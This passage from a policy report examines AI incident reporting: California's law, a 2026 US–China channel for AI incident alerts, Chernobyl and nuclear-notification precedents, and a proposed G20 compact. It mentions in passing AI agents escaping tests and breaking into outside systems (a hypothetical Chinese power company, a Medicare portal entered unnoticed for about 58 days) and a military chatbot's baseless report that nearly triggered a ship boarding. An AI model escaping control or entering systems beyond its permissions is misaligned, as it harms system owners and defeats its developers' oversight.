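California's first totals of reported incidents won't show whether confidentiality encourages companies to report, either. The law defines an incident so narrowly that a total of zero would be unsurprising even if every company complied. There will also be no earlier figures for comparison. Because reporting is compulsory, a high total might reflect fear of the $1 million penalty rather than trust that the state will keep reports secret.

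If OpenAI and Anthropic joined SAFE, it could provide a better test of whether companies stay silent for fear of foreign rivals or of lawsuits. SAFE would keep a report from foreign rivals for at least a month but leave the company open to lawsuits at home. Few existing channels protect against only one of these risks. If the companies reported many incidents they had not disclosed elsewhere, liability would seem a less important cause of silence. If they reported almost nothing, fear of foreign rivals would seem less important, unless they expected SAFE to leak.

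The test would still not show whether developers had been hiding incidents from foreign rivals or from journalists and customers, because confidential reporting keeps all of them out. Telling these apart would require reports that foreign governments could not see but the American public could, and no public channel can do this. It would be more realistic to look at what the companies reported. Many confidential reports about unusually capable models, and few about merely embarrassing ones, would suggest that developers had been hiding their progress.

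## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel through which either government could tell the other directly about a serious AI incident. California's reporting law, by contrast, keeps incident reports away from foreign governments.

### What the two governments agreed

According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The negotiators left export controls on chips out of the talks. Xi then made a state visit to the United States. When it ended on 25 September, each government published its own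 account of the results.

The White House published the American version as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council and foreign ministry both published the Chinese version, which the ministry titled *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side.

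| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Status of the dialogue | Already established | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

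Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", so the two texts probably cover the same technology. But an American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary AI agent was not superintelligent. Both texts mention a "next" exchange because the two delegations had already discussed AI during the trade talks before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

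Each text covers the incident channel in a single sentence, and neither defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. The Chinese text includes a separate promise of a memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces.

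Bessent gave slightly more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said either government would be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

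A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The Treasury leads for the United States, but China had not said who would answer on its side, according to Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu. Wang adds that the two governments disagreed about who decides whether a threat is serious, and that China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

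Chinese state media had asked for more detail than either government has provided. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss at November's AI dialogue?") that the next round should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. It quoted a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying there had been too little time in September to deal with specifics.

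### Did the November round take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue in November. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson declined to give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for that month in an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count Trump and Xi's 19 November meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised.

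The summit between Trump and Xi seems to have settled very little about AI incidents. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account from China's Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from BigGo Finance, reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be.

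The most concrete result was Bessent's statement that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. None of these accounts mentions the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

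American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue after the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China as treating the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

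### Why warn a rival about your own accident?

A government might admit an accident to its rival so that the rival doesn't mistake it for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. China's security services would see an intrusion from American machines and might retaliate. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, and could include the IP addresses the agent was using so that Chinese defenders could block it.

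The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1971, when each promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of nuclear war. Admitting to such an incident would have been humiliating, but hiding it might have led to a war that destroyed both countries. The bargain works less well for AI because nobody has agreed what counts as a dangerous incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a shared idea of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical accident as an attack.

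Wang recounts a near miss that CNN first reported on 18 September. In the spring of 2026, an AI chatbot used by American military analysts produced a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. Wang suggests that the episode led to the channel, but the only evidence is that the talks in Manhattan began two days after CNN's story, and neither government has linked the episode to the channel.

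The cargo ship case also shows the limits of self-interest as a reason to disclose. Once the Americans had cancelled the operation, China had nothing to misread, and telling Beijing would only have caused embarrassment. A state has a strong reason to warn its rival while an accident is unfolding or when the rival is likely to notice it, but much less reason to report a near miss the rival knows nothing about, even though both sides could learn from it.

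### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told neither its neighbours nor its own public. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant, but measurements elsewhere and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and initially got none. That evening, the Soviet government admitted in a statement of a few sentences on television that there had been an accident and that one reactor was damaged.

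The Soviet government probably stayed silent about Chernobyl partly because it feared that foreigners would exploit the disaster. When Mikhail Gorbachev finally addressed the country on 14 May, he accused Western governments and media of using it for an anti-Soviet campaign. His complaint had some basis. An American news agency had carried a report of 2,000 deaths, while the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people. But the rumour spread because the Soviet government had published almost nothing that could contradict it.

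Rivalry can't explain most of the secrecy, though, because the Soviet government also hid the danger from its own people. Residents of Pripyat, beside the reactor, waited about 36 hours for evacuation, and the May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had partially melted down in 1975, but the authorities did not pass on the lessons even to the Soviet operators at Chernobyl, who urgently needed them. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a long and surprisingly frank account of the accident, but they mostly blamed the operators and played down the faults in the reactor's design.

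Detection abroad therefore forced the Soviet government to admit that an accident had happened, but could not make it disclose the causes. Similarly, Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had broken in, but only OpenAI's records could explain how the agent had escaped. Moreover, many AI incidents never leave the developer's own machines, whereas radioactive fallout crosses borders.

### What the nuclear treaty requires

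Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. The convention requires countries to give notice of an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety.

The state must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then share any information it has that would help others protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the characteristics of the release and the weather. It may mark some of this information as confidential. Every member must also name a contact point available at all hours.

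The September agreement between the United States and China has no published equivalent of these provisions. An AI agreement could copy several of them fairly easily. The threshold would be harder to copy because it relies on a measurable radiation dose, and the danger posed by an escaped AI agent is largely a matter of opinion.

The convention also has gaps that an AI agreement would probably share. It leaves states free to decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, so an equivalent AI rule might not cover a military error like the one over the cargo ship. The convention has no penalties either. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied responsibility. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia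 might have argued that it had no duty to report the release.

### The call that China declined

A channel between governments is useful only if both sides answer. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, although a telephone link had connected the two defence ministries since 2008. Its defence ministry later said that the United States, by using force, had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

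China's earlier silence is more relevant to incident reporting. Although the two countries had a telephone line, China gave no warning about the balloon, and it offered a public explanation only after the Pentagon had announced the sighting. Beijing then described the balloon as a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. If that was true, China had failed to report the kind of accident that a state should want to explain to a nervous rival. If the balloon was there to spy, as the United States said, China had an obvious reason not to call.

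An AI alert might be easier than that call if there is a duty officer to receive it, because no minister would have to agree to talk. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

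### What developers would tell their governments

A government can pass on only what it knows, and it depends on developers to tell it about most AI incidents. If the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent entered had been a Chinese system, even a fast hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped during the roughly 58 days before OpenAI noticed. After that, Washington could have warned Beijing only if OpenAI had told it about the incident.

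The channel could also lead developers to disclose less. An American company that expects its report to reach the Chinese government has the same reasons to hold back as it would with a public warning. A Chinese company may worry that the US government will use its report to justify a ban.

Ding's numerical example gives a rough idea of how leaks could affect reporting. With a confidential channel that never leaks, advanced laboratories report 31.25 per cent of their dangerous findings. If each confidential report has a one-in-four chance of reaching the rival, the share falls to 25 per cent. Only advanced laboratories report confidentially in the example, so a rival that learns of a report always speeds up its research. This lowers the reporting laboratory's payoff by 3, which makes the expected loss from each report 0.75. If the chance of a leak exceeds about 52 per cent, laboratories stop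 using the confidential channel and the share falls to 18.18 per cent, the same as with public warnings alone.

Most incident reports are probably far less likely to be passed to the rival government than developers may fear. A government has little reason to tell its rival about a worrying test result that endangered nobody abroad, and those results reveal the most about a developer's progress. It would be more likely to pass on an incident that had already reached foreign systems, which the victim might discover anyway. But developers will act on what they expect their government to share, and neither government has told them what it would share.

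No published rule appears to settle whether the US or Chinese government may forward a developer's incident report to the other. California may share the reports it receives with the federal government. State law directs it to consider the risks to trade secrets and national security first, but does not control what federal officials then do with the reports. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The act would give more protection to a company's training methods than to the fact that its AI agent had escaped.

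A rule could limit an alert to the time of the incident, the systems affected and the steps defenders should take, and require the developer's consent to share anything more. That information would be enough to stop an attack and to show that it was unintended. The alert might still reveal the developer's identity, but it would leave out most of what could reveal the developer's progress.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

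On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, along with human oversight, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could in principle bind both of them, as well as the friendly countries whose systems American agents have already entered.

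The channel is still only a proposal, and the announcement leaves open whether developers would disclose incidents to the public, to their own governments or to other countries. Fear of a foreign rival should matter much less if developers disclose only to their own governments. Trump may also resist anything resembling regulation. On the day he agreed with Xi on the value of minimum guardrails, he said he would not allow strong rules meant to control or suppress AI, according to BigGo Finance.
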